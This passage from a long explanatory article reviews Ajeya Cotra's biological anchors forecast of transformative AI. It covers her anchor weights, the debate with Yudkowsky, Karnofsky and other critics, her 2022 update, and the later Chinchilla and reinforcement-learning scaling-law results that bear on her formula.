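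The cut applies only to the requirement with 2020 algorithms, and in later years the requirement can fall below 10^23 FLOP. A learning method invented in 2035 therefore can't change the weights, however much data it saves. It can affect the forecast only through the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

### How Cotra chose the weights

Cotra began with the evolution anchor, which required the most computation. She put the probability that this much computation or less would be enough at 90%. She could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or less. A training run of 10^41 FLOP was almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anyone could afford, and she doubted that even experts could be confident that it would fail.

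She then gave an 80% probability that training would need no more computation than the long-horizon anchor estimates. She regarded this anchor as a naive default that errs on the conservative side, because it assumes an ordinary network design, the usual scaling of data, and no shortcut around feedback that takes months or years. It could still underestimate the computation needed if gradient descent kept getting stuck on bad solutions, or if the network had to be far larger than a brain. She could understand someone choosing a probability closer to a third, but not much lower.

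The evolution anchor got the 10% between these two figures. The long-horizon anchor's 15% was also a remainder, what was left of the 80% after she gave 65% to the four anchors that required less compute.

Of those four, the lifetime anchor got only 5%, partly because machine learning consistently needed many more examples than people do. The market argument also counted against it, which Cotra describes as almost a factor-of-two update, although the cut had removed only 30% of the anchor's probability. The genome anchor got 10%, mainly as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

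The medium horizon got the largest weight, 30%, and the short horizon got 20%. The choice between them depended on how far researchers could shorten feedback that would naturally take months. Cotra had several techniques in mind:

- Supervisors can reward behaviour now because they expect it to pay off later, as adults praise a child for doing homework.
- Developers can train a network on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the network to produce that decision directly. DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its program for chess and Go, in roughly this way.
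- Some skills may extend to longer tasks without extra training. A network that has learned the rules of arithmetic on small numbers can apply them to large ones.
- In some tasks the model acts only at the start and then waits for the result, and simulating the wait may cost much less than running the model.

She found it highly plausible that some combination of these could shorten the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude, from months to hours or days. Shortening it to minutes or seconds would require a reduction of five or six orders of magnitude. Several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training, which would favour the short horizon.

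These techniques need infrastructure and know-how, so Cotra expected them to be more practical in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She acknowledged that a more accurate model would shift probability towards shorter horizons over time. Her model uses the same weights for every year, so the forecast for 2040 still reflects her view of what researchers could do with 2020 methods.

### Why the median hardly moves

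The three anchors with the lowest compute requirements hold 35% of the weight, so the cumulative weight reaches 50% exactly halfway through the medium-horizon anchor's 30%. If the distributions didn't overlap, the median requirement would be the medium-horizon median, 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The overlap shifts it somewhat, but it still depends mostly on how much weight lies on each side and hardly at all on how far away that weight is. Raising the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^60 FLOP or lowering the lifetime anchor a thousandfold would leave the median unchanged.

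Even large changes to the weights can cancel out. In his test for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dropped the genome anchor and gave each of the other five 20%. That puts 40% of the weight below the medium horizon and 40% above it, so the median requirement again falls in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. His later date of about 2065 must therefore have come mostly from his other changes, such as cutting the spending limit to a tenth of Cotra's.

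The dates for the individual anchors are much further apart. On Cotra's trends for prices, spending and algorithms, developers could afford the lifetime median in the late 2020s and the short-horizon median in the mid-2030s. The genome and medium-horizon medians follow in the early and mid-2040s. The long-horizon median is out of reach until at least the 2060s, and the evolution median is still slightly too expensive in 2100. (These are rough dates that leave out the gradual flattening of Cotra's curves, which delays the later ones most.)

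An alternative to the mixture came up in a discussion of *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a post about David Roodman's review of the report. It was the Bayesian rule for combining two normal distributions for the same quantity, which averages their means and gives more weight to the more precise one. Under that rule, estimates of 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP with equal uncertainty would combine into one of about 3 × 10^34, with a narrower spread than either, whereas an equally weighted mixture would leave half the probability around each original estimate.

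A mixture suits Cotra's question better than an average. The short and long horizons are different accounts of what training will require, and if one of them is right, the true requirement is unlikely to lie halfway between them. Averaging them would also nearly eliminate the chance that transformative AI arrives early.

### Why the early years depend on two weights

Under Cotra's trends, a training run of about 4 × 10^29 FLOP becomes affordable by 2036. With that year's better algorithms, it would match a run of 3 × 10^31 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. That is above the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, but at least a hundred times below the other medians. Those two anchors hold 25% of the weight, so at least half of that, about 12.5 percentage points, is within reach by 2036. Cotra's estimate for 2036 from the whole model was roughly 15%, so nearly all of it comes from the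 lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

Shifting a few percentage points of weight between anchors therefore affects the forecast for 2036 much more than the median date. If the short-horizon anchor had a weight of 15% instead of 20%, as in Epoch AI's summary, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 would fall by two or three percentage points, or about a sixth. Moving five points from the long-horizon anchor to the evolution anchor would make no visible difference.

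In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn's best guess gives 10% to the lifetime anchor, 24% to the short horizon and 1% to the genome. These three anchors require the least compute, and their total of 35% matches Cotra's. With another 35% on the medium horizon, the median compute requirement barely changes. But the lifetime and short-horizon anchors together hold 34% instead of Cotra's 25%, so on her trends the chance of transformative AI by 2036 would rise by about a third. Hobbhahn also assumed a smaller model and faster algorithmic progress, which bring his dates forward much more than the weights do.

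The late end of the forecast is less sensitive. By 2100, 1% of the largest economy would be about $2 trillion, which would buy about 2 × 10^35 FLOP at Cotra's lowest price. The largest algorithmic gain she allowed, five orders of magnitude, would make this equivalent to 2 × 10^40 FLOP in 2020. That is below the evolution anchor's median, so less than half of that anchor's 10% weight counts towards the forecast for 2100. If simulated environments raised the anchor's requirement to 10^45 FLOP, the chance of transformative AI this century would fall by at most five percentage points, from almost 80%.

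The median moves once the low-compute anchors hold about half the weight. Hobbhahn's aggressive version gives 16% to the lifetime anchor and 40% to the short horizon, which puts the median requirement inside the short-horizon range. Cotra's aggressive version, the source of her earliest plausible median of 2040, gives the same two anchors a combined 50%.

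## The dispute of 2021 and 2022 over forecasting without knowing the method

Cotra's weights cover only training methods that someone could describe in 2020. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that, unless transformative AI came within a few years, it would come from a method nobody had yet described, and that no choice of weights could make up for this. His essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, is an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with Moravec in 1988, an anonymous forecaster in 2006 and Open Philanthropy in 2020. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which in the essay means AI about as capable as a human mind.)

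### Yudkowsky's argument

To predict when people will build an artificial mind, a forecaster has to know how much computation they will be able to afford, how much they will know about building minds, and how much computation the job takes at a given level of knowledge. Affordable computation follows a fairly steady curve. Yudkowsky thought that nobody had a comparable curve for knowledge, or more than a vague idea of how much computation a given piece of knowledge saves. He thought the brain doesn't help because it shows only how much computation natural selection needed, and natural selection works nothing like an engineer.

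Yudkowsky compared computation to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about it. He was confident that a well-designed mind could need less computation than a brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do one after another with less computation.

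Yudkowsky's main example was Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec had no reason to include it in 1988, when people wrote a chess program and ran it, and nobody could train networks more than a few layers deep. Even in 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the results of 107 models because its makers had no standard way to use the same computation for one better model. Huge training runs became normal only later, and Yudkowsky thought that forecasters in 2020 were just as unable to allow for whatever came after gradient descent.

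Cotra handled her uncertainty by spreading probability over several anchors. Yudkowsky thought this useless, and illustrated why with his own joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could get a date from it without knowing the IQ needed today. He argued that a forecaster who guessed that number in five ways, put a wide range around each guess and combined them all would still know nothing about the date.

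The model allows for better methods by assuming that the computation needed halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption by applying it to the past. It seemed to imply that researchers with only the techniques of 2017 could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the computation, and that a program using 2006 techniques could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He found this absurd. He thought the halving time described researchers using the same methods with less computation, and he expected them to switch to different methods.

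Yudkowsky also thought the error made Cotra's dates too late. AI researchers want results sooner and for less money, and they are not committed to training a brain-sized network by gradient descent. If that would take until 2050, they have three decades to find something faster. He pictured the computation required falling from the evolution anchor towards the amount needed to run a single brain. In 1960 people knew so little that, even with unlimited computation, rerunning evolution might have been the least computationally demanding method available to them. Gradient descent had since cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and he saw no reason for the trend to stop there.

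But not knowing the method could also make the forecast too early. Yudkowsky suspected that networks like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would improve little beyond GPT-3's level. If so, people would have to wait for a new idea, which might not come by 2050. His imaginary opponent raises this objection, and Yudkowsky grants that it has some merit. He then separates the claim that biological anchors provide very little information about when AGI will arrive from the claim that Cotra's dates are too late, which he believed for reasons of his own. The argument about slow methods supports the second claim only if new methods appear often enough, and he said he knew much less about how often they appear than about whether better ones exist.

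### Whether more computation brings new methods

If new methods arrive at unpredictable times, a curve of affordable computation is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, argued in the comments on the essay that the arrival of new methods is connected to the growth of computation. He pointed out that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour that goes into AI had grown by only a few. He thought much of the progress in software followed from progress in hardware, because extra computation lets researchers run more experiments and makes computation-heavy methods more attractive. Astral Codex Ten reproduces much of the exchange.

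Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, raised a version of Yudkowsky's test. She asked whether image classifiers from before deep learning could match modern ones with somewhat more computation, and whether ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, could match GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu answered that every method has a range in which more computation improves it, beyond which returns fall steeply. Within an old method's range, a new method may do only a little better. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with amounts of computation that would be wasted on the old one. Kosoy took this to mean that researchers find the best method for a given amount of computation soon after that amount becomes available. She thought this could justify biological anchors as upper limits, but found it suspicious that a single smooth relation between computation and performance should hold across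 very different methods.

Christiano had some evidence from chess, where a program called Fritz won the 1995 world computer championship. He estimated that a modern program could have won it with about 50 times less computation, and that modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware therefore mattered more for matching the 1995 result. But nobody could have reached the 2015 level of play by running the old program on bigger machines, so software mattered far more for that goal. Because transformative AI would also be a new level of performance, the comparison with 2015 seems more relevant.

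Xu's account supports extrapolating total computation, but it gives less support to the neural-network anchors, which apply the 2020 scaling law to networks about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. If the methods of 2020 stop working before networks reach that size, their replacements might need a very different amount of data, and the formula would no longer give the right amount of training computation.

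### A latest date instead of a likely one

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had already conceded much of what Yudkowsky said. He thought that transformative AI would almost certainly not come from one giant run of trial and error on long tasks. He expected narrow systems to attract money and attention, generate more data and gradually take on broader work, while researchers improved their design and training. He considered the calculation useful because brute-force training is one method that would probably work. By his reasoning, the year someone could afford it is roughly the latest date to expect transformative AI, and any better method would only bring the date forward.

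He used the model, along with informal judgements about what it left out, to rule out some probabilities as hard to defend.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

Karnofsky said he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most subjects would mean a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowered his estimate to 50% because he thought such an unusual prediction carried a burden of proof.

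Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky's essay in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). His main complaint was that most of the essay attacks assumptions Cotra did not make. She had written that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may well take that route or a cheaper one, which might have nothing to do with modern machine learning. She had also warned that her model's probabilities were likely to be too high for dates like 2025, because collecting data and testing systems takes time, and too low for dates like 2075, because people would probably have found another route by then.

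Karnofsky also answered the comparison with energy. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, had reached roughly insect-like abilities at an insect's power consumption, and was now approaching the brain's. He thought computation had this kind of record. This point is central to Yudkowsky's objection, because combining guesses is uninformative only if they are unrelated to the true requirement. Even a loose relationship, accurate to within several orders of magnitude, would make some dates more likely than others.

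Yudkowsky also cited a rule attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away, and noted that Cotra's median was exactly that. Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years away, and that he knew people who had used the same analysis and arrived at fifteen or less. He also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 deserved more credit, because it would have been very good for its kind if AGI came between 2025 and 2040, as he took Yudkowsky to expect.

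The two men were partly answering different questions. Someone can accept that the model gives a latest date for transformative AI and still deny that it shows how much earlier the technology is likely to come. Karnofsky agreed that people who had other reasons to expect early dates would find no positive reason in the report to change their minds.

### What the latest date depends on

Brute-force training sets a latest date only if it would work at the estimated cost. Evolution produced intelligence, so an exact copy of it would presumably work too, if anyone could build the environment. Nobody had trained a network the size of a brain, and Yudkowsky thought the assumption that doing so would produce human-level intelligence was probably false. Karnofsky thought a design not too far from GPT's, with decades of further improvements, probably would work. His latest date therefore depends on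 a judgement about a training method. Cotra's 10% probability that all her anchors were too low allows for that judgement being wrong.

The date also depends on how long feedback takes to arrive during training. Karnofsky wrote that by 2060 developers could probably afford some of the largest training runs anyone might imagine needing. But on Cotra's trends, the median long-horizon run is unaffordable until at least the 2060s. So 2060 is a reasonable latest date if training can mostly use feedback that arrives within hours or days, but not if it needs feedback that takes years.

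A lack of training data could delay progress even if the computation is affordable. A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that GPT-3's developers had been lucky, because people had already written an enormous amount of text and any text can serve as practice in predicting the next word. No such supply exists for most kinds of difficult work. Another commenter answered that developers can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation could, for a tenth as much, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each to spend five years building training environments and collecting examples. The first commenter replied that getting data seems easy only because people have mostly worked on tasks for which it is easy.

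A rough calculation supports the sceptic's view if long tasks need human labour. The $1 billion would pay for 10,000 years of work, or 10,000 samples if each took a professional a year to prepare or judge. Cotra's formula gives a requirement of about 6.5 × 10^14 samples. Developers would have to generate nearly all of them automatically, or find a way to train with very few long ones. Karnofsky himself listed the difficulty of giving a model enough attempts at the important tasks as one reason the forecast could be too early.

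### Inputs with a single value

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected on different grounds, arguing that the elaborate model's results mostly reflected its assumptions about hardware. If computers keep getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford almost any training run, even a rerun of evolution. Nostalgebraist varied how far the price of computation falls after 2020. With no fall, the model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The chance rises to 52% if computation becomes about 860 times cheaper, and to 78% under Cotra's full forecast.

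Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for more than half of the probability by 2100, and higher spending and better algorithms account for the rest. This seems to follow from the model's design. Cotra spread her probability over about twenty orders of magnitude, so each tenfold gain should add around five percentage points, whatever produces it. The 860-fold improvement is about three orders of magnitude and adds 18 points. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander was not persuaded by the main criticism, because every forecast has background assumptions and this one is still useful for turning them into dates.

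He saw more merit in a point Nostalgebraist had made almost as an aside. Cotra had written that, of her model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and she had based that forecast mainly on one study of image classifiers. Nostalgebraist praised her for saying so but thought she had spent her time on the wrong things. Much of the research had gone into estimating what brains and evolution do, while the estimate of how fast people would improve on the methods of 2020 rested on a quick adjustment. Commentators returned to that estimate in 2026.

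Hobbhahn's post with the alternative weights criticized how the model handles such inputs. The model treats the training requirement as a probability distribution, but gives the halving times for computation prices and algorithms one fixed value each. Hobbhahn thought the halving times should also be distributions and be able to change over time, and he argued that the model was overconfident without this.

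On Cotra's trends, the median requirement of the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in the mid-2040s. If algorithms improved as fast as they had in image recognition, the date would be about 2039, provided progress did not reach her cap. If they improved at her rate but prices halved only every three and a half years, as they recently had, the date would be in the late 2040s. Both rates were plausible in 2020, but the model assigns no probability to either. Replacing the fixed values with distributions would therefore have made very early and very late dates more likely, even if the median had stayed the same.

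Hobbhahn's criticism is close to Yudkowsky's. Fixing the rate of algorithmic progress amounts to claiming to know how fast people will invent better methods. A wide distribution over that rate would have reflected the fact that nobody knew, and would have given Yudkowsky's scenario some weight. It still would not have satisfied him, because he doubted that a halving time could describe a change of method at all.

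Some critics thought the dates were too early. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that prices were likely to fall more slowly over the next fifty years than she assumed. This and another correction make the forecast later, and so uncertain that it hardly narrows what many readers already believed before 2020. The comment still recommends the model as a tool that lets people enter their own assumptions.

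### Cheap pretraining and a little fine-tuning

Other critics accepted the formula but disagreed about the horizon. Earlier in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected much earlier dates than Cotra, had published *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, which argued against using the brain's complexity or efficiency as evidence that AI is far off. In the comments, he and a reader who had discussed the report with Cotra considered how developers might train a model for long tasks without needing long feedback loops.

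Nearly all the computation would go into pretraining, the initial stage of predicting words or something similar. Developers would then fine-tune the network on long tasks, using so few samples that the average horizon would stay short even if some tasks took days. Cotra had described this possibility in 2020, and the commenter cited it as an important reason to put substantial weight on short horizons.

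Under the formula, fine-tuning on long tasks must be a very small share of the samples to keep the average horizon short. If one sample in 500,000 lasts a subjective year and the rest last a second, the average is about a minute, well inside the short-horizon band. That share of Cotra's 6.5 × 10^14 samples is still 1.3 billion year-long tasks. Developers would have enough computation to give a model far more long practice than any person gets. They would be much more likely to run out of suitable tasks and ways to judge the results than of computation.

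Whether the shortcut works depends on how much a network can carry over from pretraining. A few thousand or a few million long samples may be enough if predicting text teaches it most of what planning a project requires, but if learning to plan for a year takes many billions of year-long attempts, the average horizon becomes long again. GPT-3's performance could not settle this, because the model handled at most 2,048 tokens at a time, equivalent to several minutes of reading.

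Kokotajlo and the commenter also disagreed about whether the horizon describes the training run or the task. Kokotajlo read Cotra's definition as describing the training run, so a model that learned mostly by predicting words has a short horizon whatever people later use it for. The commenter thought the horizon should describe the task. People would expect AI to summarize documents long before it could work as a personal assistant, even if both systems began with the same pretraining, and no other input in the model could represent that difference. On Kokotajlo's reading, pretraining makes the estimated training compute nearly the same for both systems, and the forecaster needs another way to account for the harder task.

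The commenter and Kokotajlo each put all the weight on the short horizon in their own versions of the model. The commenter got a median of 2041, about ten years earlier than before, and Kokotajlo got 2031. Their dates differ because each had also changed other inputs. The commenter's ten-year shift is a better guide to how much the horizon alone can change the forecast.

### Cotra's update in 2022

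In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. She gave several reasons in her two-year update, only some of which concern how people would train the model.

The main change in training assumptions behind Ajeya Cotra's shorter 2022 timelines was that she had come to think meta-learning might be unnecessary. The need for meta-learning had been her main argument for horizons of months or years, so short horizons became more likely. She also separately considered a model trained much like GPT-3, with a horizon of about one subjective second. Her short-horizon band had averaged about 32 seconds, so this cuts the training requirement by a factor of 32, or one and a half orders of magnitude. On her 2020 trends, that reduction brings the forecast forward by about four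 years.

Her other reasons would apply whatever the training method:

- She lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine-learning research, since this would greatly speed up further progress.
- A dollar had bought more computation in 2020 than she had estimated.
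- Useful AI products might attract more investment and speed up research, which would make both spending and algorithms improve faster than in her model.
- Deep learning had kept improving with scale, in some cases faster than forecasters expected.

The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible to her, because much of machine-learning research consists of writing code and running experiments, and a model can get quick feedback on many of these steps. It is therefore hard to say how much each of the two kinds of reason contributed to the ten-year change.

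Yudkowsky had expected a new method to make Cotra's dates obsolete, but her update did not rely on one. The training methods behind the change in her median were already on her list in 2020, and she had come to think that those needing less compute were more likely to be enough.

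## Experiments of 2022 and 2023 on data needs and feedback length

While forecasters debated training methods that did not yet exist, other researchers measured two inputs to Cotra's formula: how much data a network of a given size needs, and how much more it needs when feedback arrives late. DeepMind published the main result on data in March 2022. OpenAI researchers published an experiment on feedback in January 2023, and a researcher at Epoch AI examined whether forecasters could use such results.

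### Twenty tokens per parameter

Developers training a language model with a fixed amount of computation can use a larger network only if they train it on less text. According to OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, one of Cotra's main sources for α, the best use of ten times as much computation was to make the network 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built networks of up to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had with GPT-3.

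Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They compared the models by their loss, which measures how badly a network predicts the next token, and estimated the best division in three ways. They trained each size of network for several lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of computation. They also fixed nine budgets and trained networks of many sizes on each, which gave a U-shaped curve of loss against size, with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the runs:

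loss = E + A / P^a + B / D^b

Here P is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large P and D became.

All three methods implied that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, which in practice meant about 20 tokens per parameter. If the best model size grows as computation to the power s, the best amount of text grows as computation to the power 1 − s, so Cotra's α is (1 − s)/s. OpenAI's s of 0.73 gives an α of 0.37. DeepMind's three estimates of s were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which give α values of 1.0, 1.04 and 1.17.

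Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to one detail of the training procedure. Developers usually make gradually smaller adjustments to a network's parameters, on a schedule that ends when the run does. OpenAI's team had used the same schedule for every run and taken some results partway through, while the adjustments were still large. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length, and skewed the estimate towards larger networks.

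DeepMind then tested the new rule on a full-sized model. It had trained its largest language model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and needed much less computation to run.

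### What this does to the 2020 formula

When α is 1, K is the number of samples per parameter, so the DeepMind rule sets K to 20. A network of 3 × 10^14 parameters then needs 6 × 10^15 samples, compared with 6.5 × 10^14 under the 2020 formula. The training requirement rises about ninefold for each of the neural-network anchors. On Cotra's trends, this delays their forecast dates by two and a half to four years. In the discussion under nostalgebraist's post, Hilton also estimated a delay of a few years for anyone who gives those anchors weight.

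Raising α to 1 means refitting K as well. With K left at 1,700, the formula would require 119 trillion tokens for Chinchilla, 85 times what DeepMind used. K is the number of samples the formula assigns to a network with a single parameter. Nobody would train a network that small, so researchers have to estimate K by drawing a line through the results for real networks, which have millions or billions of parameters, and extending it down to one. A steeper line through the same data gives a much lower K, which here falls from 1,700 to 20.

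The two laws give the same data requirement for a network of about 4 billion parameters, well inside the range that DeepMind tested. For a network of Chinchilla's size, the 2020 formula gives 0.8 trillion tokens, a little over half of what DeepMind used. So Cotra's version was fairly accurate for the networks of the time, and most of the ninefold difference comes from extending both laws to a network 4,000 times larger than Chinchilla.

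### How well the ratio has held up

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula from its third method. They found that the published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods implied 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit gives about 20.

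The faulty and corrected fits show again that constants and exponents change together. The correction raised the exponent for data from 0.28 to 0.37 and made its constant five times larger. Within the measured range, the error has little effect. For a 10-billion-parameter network trained on 100 billion tokens, the two fits predict losses of 2.16 and 2.17. For a network the size of a brain, however, their estimates of the best amount of data differ 26-fold, so the error would have moved Cotra's requirement by 1.4 orders of magnitude.

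The corrected fit's 80% confidence interval for s is about 0.05 wide, so the estimated data requirement at 3 × 10^14 parameters still spans a roughly fourfold range.

Later work has mostly supported a ratio of this size. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind's reported parameter counts differed by up to 15% from the counts implied by its network designs, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. When they deliberately multiplied all the counts by a constant, the ratio took a new value that was the same at every scale. Adding a constant to each count made the ratio drift as computation grew. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a ratio of 10 to 12 on two newer collections of web text, with no clear trend as computation increased.

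The table applies these rules to Cotra's brain-sized network.

| Rule | Samples per parameter | Samples | Multiple of the 2020 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 formula (K = 1,700, α = 0.8) | 2.2 | 6.5 × 10^14 | 1 |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | 10 to 12 | 3 × 10^15 | 5 |
| Corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 12 | 4 × 10^15 | 6 |
| Rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues | 20 | 6 × 10^15 | 9 |
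| DeepMind's faulty fit | 320 | 10^17 | 150 |
| α raised to 1, K left at 1,700 | 1,700 | 5 × 10^17 | 800 |

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents a and b both equal one third everywhere, and that only the constants A and B vary. If so, α would be 1, but K would still depend on those constants. The best ratio of tokens to parameters would be (B/A)^3, so a change in the text or the network that doubled B relative to A would multiply the data requirement by eight.

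The formula itself is also in some doubt. DeepMind's version adds one term for size and another for data, so it assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small network as for a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500 training runs and found that increasing size and data together helps more than the separate gains would suggest. They raised the sum of the two terms to a further power, estimated from the data. On their own runs, this cut the average error for the largest models held back for testing from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another team's runs, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

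At the scale of the largest current training runs, the two formulas give best ratios that differ by a factor of about 100. The ratios that Videau and colleagues could measure were closer to their own formula's predictions. Training a brain-sized network would take a far larger run than the largest current ones. Extending the laws to that scale requires choosing a formula as well as its constants, and the choice of formula could easily matter more than the constants.

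### A better recipe that makes the forecast later

In the same 2022 discussion, Kokotajlo said it seemed odd that discovering a more efficient way to train should delay a forecast. Nostalgebraist answered that the discovery should bring transformative AI closer, but that it delays the date in Cotra's model because the model fixes the parameter count. Her transformative network must use about as much computation to run as a brain, however well a smaller network might perform. Kokotajlo concluded that forecasters should lower the parameter count.

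If a network of 3 × 10^14 parameters would have been good enough when trained on the amount of data in the 2020 formula, then on the corrected fit, a network about a third as large, trained on twice as much data, would reach the same loss with about a quarter less computation. This extends the fit far beyond any network yet trained, but the small saving agrees with Hilton's view that the discovery was worth much less than several years of unexpected progress. The ninefold increase follows only if a brain-sized network has to be trained on the best amount of data for its size before it is transformative, and nothing about the brain establishes that.

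The change also affects the full model less than it affects the model's central values, because Cotra's distribution already gave substantial probability to an α of 1 or more.

Developers often depart from the rule for commercial reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a ratio of 20 makes training efficient but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Meta trained the smallest LLaMA-3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 1,900 tokens per parameter so that it would be cheap to run. That ratio is close to the 1,700 in the table's last row, but it has a different implication for the forecast. Developers who train this way improve ability by adding data instead of parameters, so their transformative model would probably be smaller than Cotra's.

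### Measuring skill by what it costs to learn

These results all concern prediction. Cotra had assumed that a similar law would hold for reinforcement learning, where the score may not improve smoothly. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, an agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for finishing the level. It has to learn to aim and dodge to score 5 or 10 points, but then needs little more skill to score 15 or 20. As a result, its score rises too unevenly with training for a simple law to fit.

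In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman dealt with this by measuring performance in computation. They trained networks of many sizes on the same task. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the least computation that a network of any size needed to reach the same score. For example, if reaching a score of 15 in StarPilot takes at least 10^15 FLOP, every agent that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP, even if its own training took ten times as much.

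Measured this way, performance rose with network size and amount of practice by much the same law as in language modelling. The team tested three games from Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels, as well as a one-on-one version of Dota 2 and a task where the agent labels handwritten digits. The exponent s, which sets how fast the best network size grows with computation, varied a good deal between tasks.

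Taken literally, the exponents imply values of α between 0.25 and 1.5. When scaling from GPT-3's size to Cotra's brain-sized network, the two ends of that range give data requirements that differ by four orders of magnitude. Hilton, Tang and Schulman advised against taking the exponents literally. They had measured performance partway through single runs because separate runs for every budget would have cost too much, and DeepMind had blamed this practice for OpenAI's earlier error. They thought careful measurement might put s near 0.5 for every kind of task, but called their own evidence inconclusive.

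Google DeepMind researchers made the more careful measurement in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They used separate runs for each compute budget, with settings chosen for that budget, on StarPilot and Craftax, a harder game with dungeons and enemies. They fitted their scaling law to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP and used it to predict the best network size at 10^18. The prediction was 31% too high for StarPilot and 3% too high for Craftax.

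| Task and source | s | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen games, 2023 | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Digit labelling, 2023 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Dota 2, 2023 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| StarPilot, 2026 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| Craftax, 2026 | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| Language, DeepMind 2022 | 0.46 to 0.50 | 1.0 to 1.2 |

The 2026 values are close to each other and not far from those for language, which somewhat supports the idea of a common exponent. The remaining difference still matters over a long extrapolation. From Chinchilla's size to a brain's, an α of 1.3 would require about ten times what an α of 1 would.

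The trend in Craftax was also less regular than a single exponent can describe. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14, and beat it again at 10^15. The researchers think that agents in the middle of this range were giving up the fighting skills they had already learned to focus on entering the dungeon. An agent that swaps one skill for another does not need a larger network, and a smaller network gets more practice for the same computation.

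Tasks vary most in how long a network of a given size must train, rather than in their exponents. In the 2023 experiments, digit labelling and Dota 2 had similar exponents, but a network of the same size had to train about 2,000 times as long on Dota 2 to use computation efficiently. For prediction tasks, OpenAI had earlier found only a 20-fold difference between small images and text. A factor of 2,000 is roughly the gap between neighbouring horizon bands in Cotra's model. Hilton, Tang and Schulman suspected that the delay before rewards explains much of the difference between digit labelling and Dota 2, though they also differ in many other ways.

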